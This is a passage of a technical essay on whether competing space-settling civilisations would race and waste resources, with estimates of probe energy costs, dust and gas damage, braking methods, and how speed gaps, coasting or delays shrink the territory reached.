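With the direct flights that Armstrong and Sandberg propose, selection would act over only two or three generations. Hanson's 2008 chapter rules out such flights by assuming that no probe can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage, which makes frequent stops the quickest way to travel far. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a probe could be engineered to make that crossing.

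How much a racer can gain by sacrificing everything else to speed also depends on the length of the hops. In the invented example, colonists spend half of each generation at the site, so a quicker launch makes a large difference. But if a 20-year stop came before a flight of a million light-years at almost the speed of light, the stop would be only two parts in 100,000 of the total time. A racer that sacrificed everything to eliminate the stop would gain no more than that.

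A defender of Hanson can reply that direct flights may become uncompetitive beyond a certain range. Suppose the limit is ten times the typical distance between galaxies. Ord's figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies puts that limit at about 100 million light-years, so a lineage would need some 170 hops to reach the edge. That would allow more selection than three generations, but far less than the 1.6 billion hops needed by colonists who travel ten light-years at a time. Probes that gathered material and copied themselves in flight would also add generations, but they would have to accelerate everything they picked up to their own speed.

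Sandberg concedes that the direct-flight plan demonstrated that settlement on this scale is possible, without trying to make it as fast as possible, and that competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies. Hanson is also cautious, giving at least a 5% chance that all his assumptions together will describe at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### How much the racers would use up

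Hanson never estimates what fraction of the resources the race would consume, though the title *Burning the Cosmic Commons* suggests an enormous loss. In a recent online discussion, a commenter who appears to be Toby Ord points this out and adds that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. For example, the racers might use most of the starlight that reaches them during the race, but that is a tiny part of all the light those stars will ever emit. By a rough calculation, a colony that captured all the light of a Sun-like star for a thousand years before launching would use about a ten-millionth of the star's lifetime output, and less than a ten-billionth of the energy contained in its mass.

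The commenter once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources, but after looking into the question now puts the chance at about 30%, because extra energy adds less and less speed near the speed of light, faster craft need better shielding, and it is difficult to use up a star's long-term energy quickly. The commenter also doubts that settlers within a galaxy would evolve towards locust-like behaviour, since probes could probably reach every star in one or two hops, but is somewhat more concerned about this between galaxies. The commenter thinks we are quite ignorant about the whole subject, and that extreme waste is plausible enough to deserve investigation.

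The damage done by a race depends on how fast a colony can consume a star. If it could use only the star's light, a short race would do little damage. If it could turn matter directly into energy, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes, it could burn far more before moving on. Sandberg allows for perfect conversion and still finds that powering the fastest feasible expansion would take very little compared with the space it reached. He makes an exception for competitors that launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success. He also warns that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, because an expander that waited for the universe to cool could do far more computation with the same energy.

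Even if pure expanders burn only a small share of the resources they reach, a slower, value-burdened expander may not get the rest. It would gain nothing if the pure expanders arrived first everywhere and stayed to defend what they had reached, but it could inherit nearly everything left if they moved on, as Hanson's racers do. The amount of fuel the pure expanders burned hardly affects which outcome occurs.

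### Where the variation would come from

Shulman expects machines to use error correction, which would remove the variation that selection needs. This is a good reply to the idea that values must erode along the way, but it is less effective against a pure expander present from the start, because the same methods would preserve its goals equally well. Hanson's argument depends on faithful inheritance, since a fast lineage has to stay fast for many generations to win. He thinks one or two colonists determined to win at any cost might be enough if the race is long enough.

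Selection can also act only on colonists' behavior. An expander with other aims that followed Shulman's plan and raced exactly as hard as its rivals would be indistinguishable from them at the front, so those aims would survive there unless they slowed it down. Hanson's conclusion that frontier colonists will mainly value staying at the front therefore requires other values to interfere with racing at least a little.

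If machines can keep their goals fixed, the variety of values at the front depends largely on who is allowed to leave. Hanson imagines, as an extreme case, a central government that holds every colonist to one standard personality for a million years, each working to prevent deviation in neighbours, descendants and future selves. Such a government could keep settlement as slow as it liked, but only if it were in place before a varied group of colonists got away. While the home region is still growing quickly, it can send later and better craft to overtake anyone who breaks the rules. As that growth slows, colonists who left early become harder to catch, and eventually neither threats nor rewards from home can influence the front.

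## Whether probes near the speed of light are cheap

The claim that an expander can care about other things and lose little territory depends on every serious expander being able to reach nearly the same speed. Armstrong and Sandberg made the most detailed estimate of the energy needed to send a self-replicating probe from the Solar System to every galaxy within range. Their most energy-intensive version would take six hours of the Sun's output with a 30-gram payload, and 11,400 years of it with a 500-tonne payload.

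They use exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows, whether or not anyone can build it yet. They assume that people will eventually reproduce anything that happens in nature and automate any task people can perform.

### Six hours of sunlight

The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun, built with material from Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface powers the first mines and factories, which put collectors into orbit, and these beam back power for more mining. If each batch takes five years to build, the whole planet is dismantled in about 31 years. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

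A rocket that launched itself would use most of its fuel to accelerate the rest of its fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use a launcher that stays behind in their design. It could be a coilgun, which pulls the probe along a track with magnets, or a laser or particle beam that pushes the probe. They assume that solar collectors turn a third of the sunlight they receive into useful energy and that the launcher transfers half of that energy to the probe.

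At the other end no machinery is waiting, so the probe has to carry a braking rocket. Its mass at launch depends on the speed v that it must shed and the speed u of its exhaust:

launch mass / payload mass = [γ(1 + v/c)]^(c/u)

Because of the exponent, a slower exhaust requires a much heavier rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg give exhaust speeds of 0.04c for fission, 0.084c for fusion and 0.57c for antimatter. A fusion rocket that stops a 30-gram payload weighs 20 kilograms if the probe arrives at 0.5c, 13.6 tonnes at 0.8c and 1.3 billion tonnes at 0.99c. An antimatter rocket that stops the same payload from 0.99c weighs 3.2 kilograms.

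Some probes will hit dust and explode. If a probe with frontal area A flies a distance d through space containing ρ grains per unit volume that are large enough to destroy it, one arrival takes about e^(Aρd) launches. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules. At 0.99c, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much energy. For a probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre, the formula gives 31 launches for the most distant galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 for every galaxy. At 0.8c and below, they allow two.

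| Braking | Launch mass, 30 g payload | Speed | Probes | Total energy (joules) | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 231 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kilograms | 0.99c | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
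| No main rocket | 1 kilogram | 0.99c | 165 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch times include losses in the collectors and the launcher. Faster probes can also reach more galaxies, which is part of why their numbers rise. The last design relies on the expansion of space to slow the probe, so it suits only the most distant targets. Armstrong and Sandberg add that aiming at galaxy clusters and spreading out from there could cut the energy by another factor of 100 or 1,000.

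### The assumptions that carry the result

Payload mass makes the largest difference. The 500-tonne replicator weighs 17 million times as much as the 30-gram one, and every launch time in the table rises by that factor. Each fusion probe would then weigh 250 million tonnes, though all 1.5 billion would use only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. A civilisation that can take planets apart could therefore launch them even in this pessimistic case. But launching them would take 11,400 years, which is a long delay if a rival needs only six hours.

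The exhaust speeds look optimistic for fusion. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) gives an exhaust speed of 0.033c for Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s. A more recent concept, the direct fusion drive, might reach 0.05c. By the rocket formula, stopping 30 grams from 0.8c would take about 100,000 tonnes with the direct fusion drive and nearly nine billion tonnes with Daedalus's exhaust, instead of 13.6 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure assumes that all the energy from fusing deuterium with tritium goes into the exhaust. Bailer-Jones points out that this reaction gives off a neutron, which a magnetic nozzle can't steer because it has no charge.

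The antimatter figure sets the energy allowed for the fuel equal to the mass-energy of the five-kilogram probe, which assumes that no energy is lost in making the antimatter. If production were 1% efficient, the launch would take about 34 hours instead of 2.3, which is still a very short time. Storing antimatter safely for hundreds of millions of years may be the harder problem.

The number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the area of the probe's front. Doubling the area from one square centimetre to two raises the launches per galaxy from 31 to more than 900, and a front of ten square centimetres would need about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a rocket that folds up while coasting and unfolds to brake. Packed to the density of water behind a one-square-centimetre front, their antimatter probe would be 50 metres long, which is conceivable, but the 15-tonne fusion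 probe would be 150 kilometres long. The fusion probe would need a wider front and better protection against dust.

Launching the probes is also difficult. A coilgun stretching from the Sun to the orbit of Mercury would have to accelerate a probe at about a million times Earth's gravity to reach 0.99c. Lasers and particle beams would not need a track. Dust inside the Milky Way might rule out launching directly from the Sun, so Armstrong and Sandberg suggest staging points roughly ten thousand light-years outside the galaxy. Using them would add little time.

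If antimatter braking or something equally good is possible, very fast probes still need few resources by cosmic standards. If it isn't, even 0.8c may be hard to reach with small probes, and anything much faster would take an absurd amount of energy.

### What each step closer to light costs

Armstrong and Sandberg weren't looking for the highest possible speed. Sandberg later did, assuming that a mature civilisation can turn matter completely into energy. Suppose it makes a fraction f of its stock of mass into probes and converts the rest into launch energy. The probes need (γ − 1) times their own mass-energy and the rest of the stock supplies (1 − f)/f times as much, so

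γ = 1/f

If the expander burns half its stock to launch the other half, the launched half reaches γ = 2, or 0.87c. To reach γ = 100, the expander has to burn 99% of the stock.

Braking adds to this, because even a perfect rocket, whose exhaust is pure light, needs a launch mass of at least γ(1 + v/c) times its payload. Sandberg gives multipliers of 3.7 at γ = 2, 5.8 at γ = 3 and 19.9 at γ = 10. Dividing f by this multiplier gives 1 − v/c, the share of the original stock that arrives as payload. That share is one hundredth at 0.99c and one millionth at 0.999999c.

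The quantity 1 − v/c is also the largest speed gap that an expander can suffer, since no rival can do better than light. Call it ε in this sense. Close to c,

ε ≈ 1/(2γ²), so γ ≈ 1/√(2ε)

If something at the destination stops the probe, launching a payload of mass m takes about γmc² of energy, which grows as 1/√ε. If the probe instead brakes with an ideal rocket, its launch mass is about 2γm and the launch energy is about 2γ²mc², which equals mc²/ε. Getting ten times closer to the speed of light therefore takes about three times the energy with outside braking and ten times with an ideal rocket. For a rocket with exhaust speed u, the energy grows as ε to the power −(1 + c/u)/2, so getting ten times closer would take about 24 times the energy with Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter rocket and nearly three million times with their fusion rocket.

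The next table shows how long the Sun would take to emit enough energy to launch one 30-gram payload to each of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate, assuming no losses and no spares.

| Gap to light, ε | γ | Launch mass with ideal rocket | Sunlight, outside braking | Sunlight, ideal rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 7.1 | 0.42 kg | 0.9 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 71 | 4.2 kg | 10 seconds | 23 minutes |
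| 10⁻⁶ | 707 | 42 kg | 100 seconds | 39 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 22,400 | 1.3 tonnes | 53 minutes | 4.5 years |
| 10⁻¹² | 707,000 | 42 tonnes | 28 hours | 4,500 years |

In the last two rows with an ideal rocket, collecting the energy would take longer than the time it saves. On a flight of a billion light-years, a probe at ε = 10⁻⁹ arrives only one year after light, so collecting energy for 4,500 years to go faster would save at most a year. If braking is nearly ideal and energy is the only limit, an expander with one star does best by balancing the time spent collecting energy against the time lost in flight. Over that distance, the best speed for 30-gram payloads is near ε = 2 × 10⁻⁹, with about two years of collecting and two years lost on the way. For 500-tonne payloads it is near ε = 9 × 10⁻⁶, with roughly 9,000 years of each. An expander that first settled some nearby stars would have more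 power and could get closer to the speed of light.

### Dust

The energy of a collision grows with speed, and a probe's ability to absorb it depends on its mass. Sandberg sets the limit where one impact carries enough energy to break every chemical bond in the probe. For diamond, that takes about 66 million joules per kilogram, written k here. A probe of mass m that has to survive a grain of mass m_d is then limited to

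γ = 1 + km/(m_d c²)

Sandberg considers a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, about a tenth of a millimetre across, a plausible common hazard. A five-kilogram probe could survive hitting one only up to γ = 2.5, or 0.91c, so Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probe would be lost if it hit one at 0.99c. A one-tonne probe could survive up to γ = 295, and a ten-tonne probe up to about 2,900. Each tenfold increase in mass cuts the gap between the probe's maximum safe speed and the speed of light a hundredfold.

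These are upper limits, since a real probe would fail well before its last bond broke. At high speed, the debris bores into the probe in a narrow cone, severely damaging some of the structure but sparing most of it. Sandberg suggests a tenth of the bond energy as a stricter limit. Even under that limit, the wide fusion probe, with a front of one square metre, would need only two launches per galaxy, given the dust distribution that Armstrong and Sandberg use.

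Protection against dust makes launch energy rise faster with speed. The mass needed to survive a given grain grows in proportion to γ − 1, and so does the launch energy per kilogram. The launch energy per probe therefore grows as 1/ε, even if the probe brakes by outside means. To survive the tenth-of-a-millimetre grain at ε = 10⁻⁶, each probe would need a mass of about 2.4 tonnes. Launching 20 billion of them would still take only about three months of the Sun's full output.

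The number of large grains in space is very uncertain. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) modelled a one-gram craft flying to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c, and found that a single grain larger than 15 micrometres could destroy it. With the standard distribution of grain sizes, the chance of meeting one on the way is about 10⁻⁵⁰. Measurements of interstellar particles near the Solar System give a chance of about 8 in 100 million for grains above 10 micrometres. At that rate, a one-square-centimetre front crossing 100,000 light-years of similar space would face a risk of about 2%. Sandberg's extrapolations to a flight across the plane of the Milky Way put the largest grain at 7,000 to 20 million times the diameter of a typical one.

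Hoang and colleagues calculated that small dust grains would erode about half a millimetre from the front of a craft on the way to Alpha Centauri and melt the material to a somewhat greater depth. The erosion could be up to three times as deep if there is more gas and dust along the route. The team recommended a needle-shaped craft with one to three millimetres of graphite in front. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), a later study of a mission to the same star system, still uses the team's half-millimetre estimate. Bailer-Jones suggests a shield about a centimetre thick, and notes that nobody has done impact experiments even at 0.05c to 0.1c.

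Extending the calculation to the speeds that matter here is risky. If we use Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic dust density and assume, as Hoang and colleagues do, that half of each grain's energy goes into evaporation, a probe at 0.99c would lose about 40 grams from each square centimetre of its front over a billion light-years. That would destroy a bare 30-gram replicator but remove less than 1% of a five-kilogram needle. The true loss may be lower, because fragments at that speed penetrate deeply and spread their energy. But *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) notes that there is no theory of how grains at such speeds damage a solid target. It suggests covering the front of the craft with ice that the craft keeps renewing.

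### Gas, heat and radiation

Between the grains there is gas, which acts on a fast craft like the beam of a particle accelerator. The power arriving on each square metre of the front is

I = γ(γ − 1)ρc²v

where ρ is now the density of the gas. One factor of γ appears because the craft's clocks run slow, so more protons arrive in each of its seconds, and the factor γ − 1 gives the energy of each proton. With 600,000 protons per cubic metre, a typical value inside a galaxy, Sandberg finds 46 kilowatts per square metre at γ = 2 and 150 at γ = 3.

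The probe radiates this heat away. A one-metre cube reaches 1,800 kelvin, about the melting point of iron, at γ = 12.2. A rod of the same length with a front of one square centimetre has far more surface relative to its front, so it doesn't reach that temperature until γ = 96.

More recent calculations don't overturn these figures. Hoang and colleagues found that gas of ordinary density would heat a craft at 0.2c only to about room temperature. Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, simulated larger craft and found that the gas barely slowed them. An eight-tonne hull lost about a billionth of its speed over ten light-years.

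The numbers don't support Gangwar's further conclusion that no passive material could survive the heat on a large craft above a few tenths of the speed of light. The paper gives a heat load of 36.4 megawatts for a craft ten metres in radius at 0.99c, but its formula gives that load at 0.9c. Spread over the front, that is 116 kilowatts per square metre, which a surface can radiate away at about 1,200 kelvin. At 0.99c the formula gives about 460 megawatts and a front temperature of about 2,300 kelvin. That would melt iron, but it is below the 4,000 kelvin that Hoang and colleagues list as graphite's melting point.

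Space between galaxies is much emptier. Ordinary matter averages about one proton per four cubic metres across the universe, about 2.4 million times less dense than the gas in Sandberg's estimate. At that density his cube could reach a γ of about 18,000 before it got as hot. The probe would have to start outside its home galaxy and brake before entering the next one, because at that speed even a short stretch of interstellar gas would melt it.

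Beyond that, the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, becomes a problem because a fast craft meets it as high-energy radiation from ahead. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, found that near γ = 10⁸ its photons would start producing pairs of electrons and positrons in the hull and drag would become serious. They set aside ordinary radiation damage, assuming advanced technology would deal with it. Heat would stop Sandberg's cube at a much lower γ. By Gangwar's formula for radiation drag, the background would heat the cube to 1,800 kelvin at a γ of roughly half a million.

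Accumulated damage may matter more than temperature. Over a billion light-years at 0.99c, a probe with a one-square-centimetre front would meet protons carrying about 200 billion joules. If the probe weighed five kilograms, that would be 40 billion joules per kilogram, hundreds of times the energy in its chemical bonds. The energy would arrive so slowly that the probe would stay cold, and much of it would escape through the sides if the probe were a thin needle, but the collisions would keep knocking atoms out of place. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022) also point out in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* that particles stopping inside a shield produce X-rays, which add to the radiation dose the electronics receive.

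Placing the replicator at the back of the needle, behind metres of fuel, could reduce the damage, and magnetic fields could turn aside charged particles. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that the probe repairs itself in flight. But nobody has designed a system that would keep working under such a dose for over a hundred million years, as measured on board. Yurtsever and Wilkinson consider only speeds below about 0.64c (γ = 1.3) safe within a galaxy, because above that speed protons begin to create new particles when they strike the hull. Current shielding studies assume much lower speeds. *Beyond Beryllium* (2026), a search for better shield materials, assumes 0.12c, at which each proton carries little more than a thousandth of the energy it would at 0.99c.

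### Laser sails and magnetic brakes today

Present hardware is weak evidence of what a mature civilisation could build, but it shows which parts of the plan have any experimental support. The best-known attempt was Breakthrough Starshot, a programme to push gram-scale sails to 0.2c with a huge laser. Its executive director told Scientific American that the programme was on hold (*How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*). Benford (2026), in *Starshot is a success part I*, replies that it paused in 2024 after its first phase had achieved its aim of identifying problems that could stop the project and checking whether credible solutions exist.

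Norder, Keşkekler and Norte (2026), in *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails*, shone a laser on a lightsail mirror 200 nanometres thick and a few millimetres wide, held by thin tethers. The light pushed it 1.75 micrometres in about 50 microseconds, roughly 10,000 times further than earlier experiments had moved such a mirror. The laser's intensity was about 3% of what Starshot would need. Heat then bent the mirror more than the light had pushed it, and simulations suggested that temperature differences of only about 8 °C were enough to make it buckle. The team calculates that a 45-centimetre version carrying one gram could reach 90 kilometres per second, or 0.03% of the speed of light, after five minutes under a 48-megawatt beam.

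Much higher speeds need much larger lasers. Bailer-Jones estimates that reaching even 0.085c with a very light sail takes a laser of about 100 gigawatts and a telescope array roughly a kilometre across, because the beam spreads out before a weaker laser can bring the sail to that speed. The most powerful lasers that can run for long periods produce about one megawatt. The Dyson swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would supply ample power, but its builders would still need to aim the beam and find a sail that survives it.

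A laser at home can't stop the sail at its destination. The main proposal for braking with an outside force is a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field drags on the charged particles in interstellar gas. An electric sail uses a grid of charged wires in much the same way. Bailer-Jones reports that both could slow a craft significantly, but they would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even if made from materials that don't exist yet.

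With sails this heavy, the low-energy column of the energy table would not hold for small payloads. If a magnetic sail weighed ten tonnes, a 30-gram payload would need less energy with Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter rocket at any γ below about 680. The same sail would add only 2% to the mass of a 500-tonne payload. Magnetic braking also needs gas to push against, so the probe must enter the target galaxy at high speed, where Sandberg's heating limits of γ = 12 to 96 apply. An expander can't combine the modest energy needs of braking against an external medium with the very high speeds possible in empty space, unless it finds something to brake against outside galaxies.

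### Whether everyone meets the same ceiling

Energy limits the speed of an expander that can brake only with fission or fusion. With antimatter or a good external brake, the lower limit in most cases is set by what the probe's materials can withstand. An expander with the power of one star and 500-tonne payloads would have enough energy to reach a γ of about 240 with an ideal rocket, but inside a galaxy heat would keep its probes well below that unless they were extremely slender. The two limits are close only for small probes that stay between galaxies, and with power from a few more stars, materials would again set the lower limit.

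The table shows how much speed a rival could possibly gain by breaking through each ceiling.

| What limits the probe | Highest γ | Largest possible speed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion braking | 1.7 | 20% |
| Antimatter braking, as costed above | 7.1 | 1% |
| Heat in interstellar gas, one-metre cube | 12 | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Heat in interstellar gas, one-metre rod | 96 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heat in intergalactic gas, one-metre cube | 18,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
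| Heat from the microwave background, one-metre cube | 500,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Every expander faces the same laws of physics, but one with more resources can raise these speed limits. Sandberg notes that, as far as dust is concerned, an expander could keep building heavier and better-shielded probes and go ever faster. The limit from heat can also be raised somewhat. A rod four times as long has about four times the surface, so it could fly at twice the γ if the heat spread along its whole length. Sandberg's analysis of races starts from the advantage that more resources give.

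However, extra energy adds less and less speed as a probe nears the speed of light. Where launch energy grows as 1/ε, an expander that keeps back a tenth of its energy for other purposes widens its gap to light, ε, by only about a ninth. If its rival flies at γ = 100, the expander is about six parts in a million slower. A bigger energy budget gives only a small advantage even when high speeds take a lot of energy, because each extra joule then adds very little speed. Keeping back a tenth of the energy would slow the fusion probe at 0.8c by about 0.3% and the antimatter probe at 0.99c by about 0.07%.

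Differences in technology could matter far more. An expander that braked with fusion rockets, either because it didn't know how to make antimatter or because it considered antimatter too dangerous, would be 19% slower than a rival with antimatter rockets and the same resources. Sandberg expects competitors to have reason to wait until their technology is mature before launching, which would remove most of this difference if they all learn the same things. An expander that launched early with fusion rockets would need a head start of about 240 million years to stay ahead over a distance of a billion light-years.

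## What a slower or later expander loses when it has no rival

An expander with no rival loses only the galaxies that the expansion of space carries out of range before its probes arrive. The number it loses depends on how fast the probes travel and on whether they coast to their targets after a single launch or stop at waypoints, where a probe or its successor uses local resources to accelerate again.

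### Stopping to accelerate again

With frequent waypoints, an expander can keep up a steady speed v and so reach v/c times as far as light. Cubing this gives the share of the volume:

volume settled / volume reachable = (v/c)³

Ord notes that an expander travelling at a tenth of the speed of light reaches only a thousandth of the matter that light could. An expander that is only slightly slower than another loses much less. If it is slower by a small fraction ε, it settles (1 − ε)³ as much volume, a loss of about 3ε. An expander slower by one part in a million therefore loses three parts in a million, or about 60,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. With Shulman's illustrative gap of one part in a trillion, it would lose 0.06 of a galaxy on average.

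The cubic law treats the frontier as a smooth sphere growing at a steady speed. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) compared this model with expansion across a map of more than 40,000 galaxies and found it a good approximation. Ord warns that the approximation becomes unreliable below about 2% of the speed of light, because such a slow expander never gets far enough for the clumps and voids in the distribution of galaxies to average out.

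The stops take up little of the journey. Sandberg suggests waypoints might be about 100 million parsecs (326 million light-years) apart, the size of the large voids between galaxies. A probe would then make about 50 stops on its way to the edge of the reachable region. If it took 40 years to start using the resources at each stop, the frontier would end up at most 2,000 light-years short. If each stop took a thousand years, the frontier would end up at most 50,000 light-years short, or three parts in a million of the region's radius. Detours could matter more. If a waypoint lies off the straight route by 1% of the hop's length, that hop becomes longer by one part in 20,000.

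### Launching once and coasting

A coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, although no force acts on it. The galaxies further along its route are receding from its starting point, so it passes each one more slowly than the last. Its momentum relative to its surroundings falls as 1/a, where a is the scale factor. At speeds near that of light, momentum is proportional to γv, so a fast probe can lose much of its momentum before its speed drops noticeably. *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons* works out the resulting speed. If p stands for γv/c at launch, the probe's speed when space has grown by a factor a is

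v(a) = cp / √(a² + p²)

A probe launched at 0.99c still passes galaxies at 0.96c when space has doubled in size, about 11 billion years from now, and at 0.57c when space has grown tenfold. A probe launched at 0.8c has slowed to 0.55c and 0.13c at those same times.

As with light, adding up the probe's comoving steps of v dt/a gives its total reach:

reach = ∫ cp dt / (a√(a² + p²)), from now to infinity

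Barnes, Francis and colleagues, in *Joining the Hubble Flow*, give an equivalent integral that works for any history of expansion. It has a simple solution if space grows exponentially at a constant rate H. Then dt = da/(Ha), light can reach a distance R = c/H, and

reach/R = ∫ p da / (a²√(a² + p²)), from a = 1 to infinity

= (√(1 + p²) − 1)/p

= √((γ − 1)/(γ + 1))

The last step uses p² = γ² − 1. The universe's expansion isn't yet exponential, so the formula needs checking. Armstrong and Sandberg solved the full equations numerically for three launch speeds, and Sandberg puts the limit for light at 4.71 billion parsecs.

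| Launch speed | Reach by the formula (billion parsecs) | Reach by full calculation (billion parsecs) | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.26 | 1.24 | 116 million |
| 0.8c | 2.36 | 2.33 | 762 million |
| 0.99c | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.13 billion |
| c | 4.71 | 4.71 | about 6.3 billion |

The formula is within 2% of the full calculation at all three speeds. For much faster probes it underestimates the loss by about 5%, which makes little difference here. The galaxy count in the last row extends Armstrong and Sandberg's figures to the speed of light. It is lower than Ord's 20 billion mainly because they counted only bright galaxies.

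Armstrong and Sandberg's universe is also slightly smaller. Their distance of 4.71 billion parsecs is 15.4 billion light-years, while more recent measurements give about 16.6 billion. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (Heyl, 2013) uses nearly the same mix of matter and dark energy as they do, and its result comes to 4.74 billion parsecs at their expansion rate. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) uses newer data, and its figures imply 16.7 billion light-years. The fractions in this section hardly depend on which value is right.

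An expander that launches each probe once at 0.99c, without waypoints, loses about 35% of the reachable volume, even though the probes start only 1% slower than light. Each probe gets only 87% as far as light, and volume scales with the cube of distance (0.87³ ≈ 0.65). Relaunching from waypoints would cut the loss to 3%.

| Launch speed | γ | Volume lost with frequent waypoints | Volume lost with a single launch |
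|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.15 | 87.5% | 98% |
| 0.8c | 1.67 | 49% | 87.5% |
| 0.99c | 7.1 | 3.0% | 35% |
| 0.9965c | 12 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 0.99995c | 96 | 0.016% | 3.1% |
| 0.999994c | 300 | 0.0017% | 1.0% |
| 0.9999999985c | 18,000 | 0.0000005% | 0.017% |

At high γ, the fraction of volume lost is about 3/(2γ²) with waypoints and 3/γ with a single launch. To lose no more than 1%, an expander needs a γ of about 12 with waypoints or about 300 with a single launch. Inside a galaxy, a one-metre cube could just withstand the heat at a γ of 12, but not even a slender rod could withstand it at 300.

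Coasting also makes small differences in speed more important. For two single-launch expanders whose speeds differ by a small fraction ε, differentiating the reach formula gives a difference in reach of about γε, and so a difference in volume of

volume lost ≈ 3γε

This holds as long as ε is much smaller than 1/γ². Near the speed of light, a tiny difference in speed means a much larger difference in momentum, and momentum determines how long a coasting probe stays fast. At 0.99c, an expander that is slower by one part in a million loses 21 parts in a million of the volume instead of three. An expander that kept back a tenth of its energy and flew 0.07% slower, as in the earlier example with antimatter rockets, would lose 0.2% of its volume with waypoints and 1.5% without them.

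Large differences in technology matter much more. With single launches, an expander limited to fusion rockets at 0.8c would reach only 18% as many galaxies as one with antimatter rockets at 0.99c. If both used waypoints, it would reach 53% as many.

### What waypoints recover

Dividing the reach with waypoints, v/c, by the reach of a single launch gives

reach with waypoints / reach with one launch = 1 + 1/γ

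Slow probes therefore go almost twice as far with waypoints, which agrees with Ord's statement that coasting can cut reach by up to 50%. The gain is 14% at 0.99c and 1% at a γ of 100.

Stuart Armstrong's numerical calculations for Sandberg's paper support this rule. At 0.5c, a single launch reaches 1.24 billion parsecs. Stopping to accelerate again every billion years raises that to 2.31 billion, and continual re-acceleration to 2.36 billion, gains of 86% and 90%. At 0.8c the gains are 60% and 61%. For continual re-acceleration, the formula predicts gains of 87% at 0.5c and 60% at 0.8c. Sandberg also gives the maximum reach of a coasting probe as its launch speed divided by H, but this is the distance for continual re-acceleration. At 0.5c it is nearly double the paper's numerical result for a single launch.

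By the formulas above, waypoints add the most distance at about 0.8c and the most volume near 0.92c, where the extra territory is almost half of everything reachable. Sandberg instead concludes that they add the most volume near 0.8c.

Stopping even once to launch a new probe greatly reduces the loss. If a probe launched at 0.99c stops when space has grown about fourfold and launches a successor at the same speed, the lineage reaches 94% as far as light instead of 87%. Its share of the reachable volume rises from 65% to 83%, compared with 97% for continual re-acceleration. The stop would come about 12 billion light-years out in comoving distance, at a galaxy the expander had to reach anyway. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan of launching directly at every galaxy therefore gives up much of its potential territory for simplicity. Sandberg points out that a waypoint needs few resources, since it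 has to launch only one probe, or enough spares to ensure that one survives the next leg.

Heyl calculated that a rocket that instead kept accelerating at the strength of Earth's gravity could cover 99% of the maximum distance in about a century by its own clocks. But its γ would climb to around 14 billion, far beyond any of the limits set by heat.

### Exchanging time for speed

Waiting before launch also shrinks the final territory, since the reachable region gets smaller every year. Space has a scale factor of 1 today, so a year's delay takes one light-year off the radius. With a radius of 16.6 billion light-years, the fraction of the volume lost is

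3 / 16.6 billion ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion per year

Ord rounds the loss from each year of delay to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. The fraction is nearly the same at any expansion speed above 2% of the speed of light.

With waypoints, a speed gap ε also takes a fraction ε off the radius, so it loses as much volume as a delay of

D ≈ 16.6 billion × ε years

With single launches the equivalent delay is γ times longer, or about 118 billion × ε years at 0.99c.

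| Delay | Volume lost | Galaxies lost, out of 20 billion | Equivalent speed gap with waypoints | Equivalent speed gap with single launches at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 or 4 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,600 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | 3.6 million | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 360 million | 0.6% | 0.085% |

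For much longer delays, the loss is no longer proportional to the time waited. Ord estimates that waiting a billion years would lose about 20% of the galaxies and waiting 10 billion about 80%. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be within reach.

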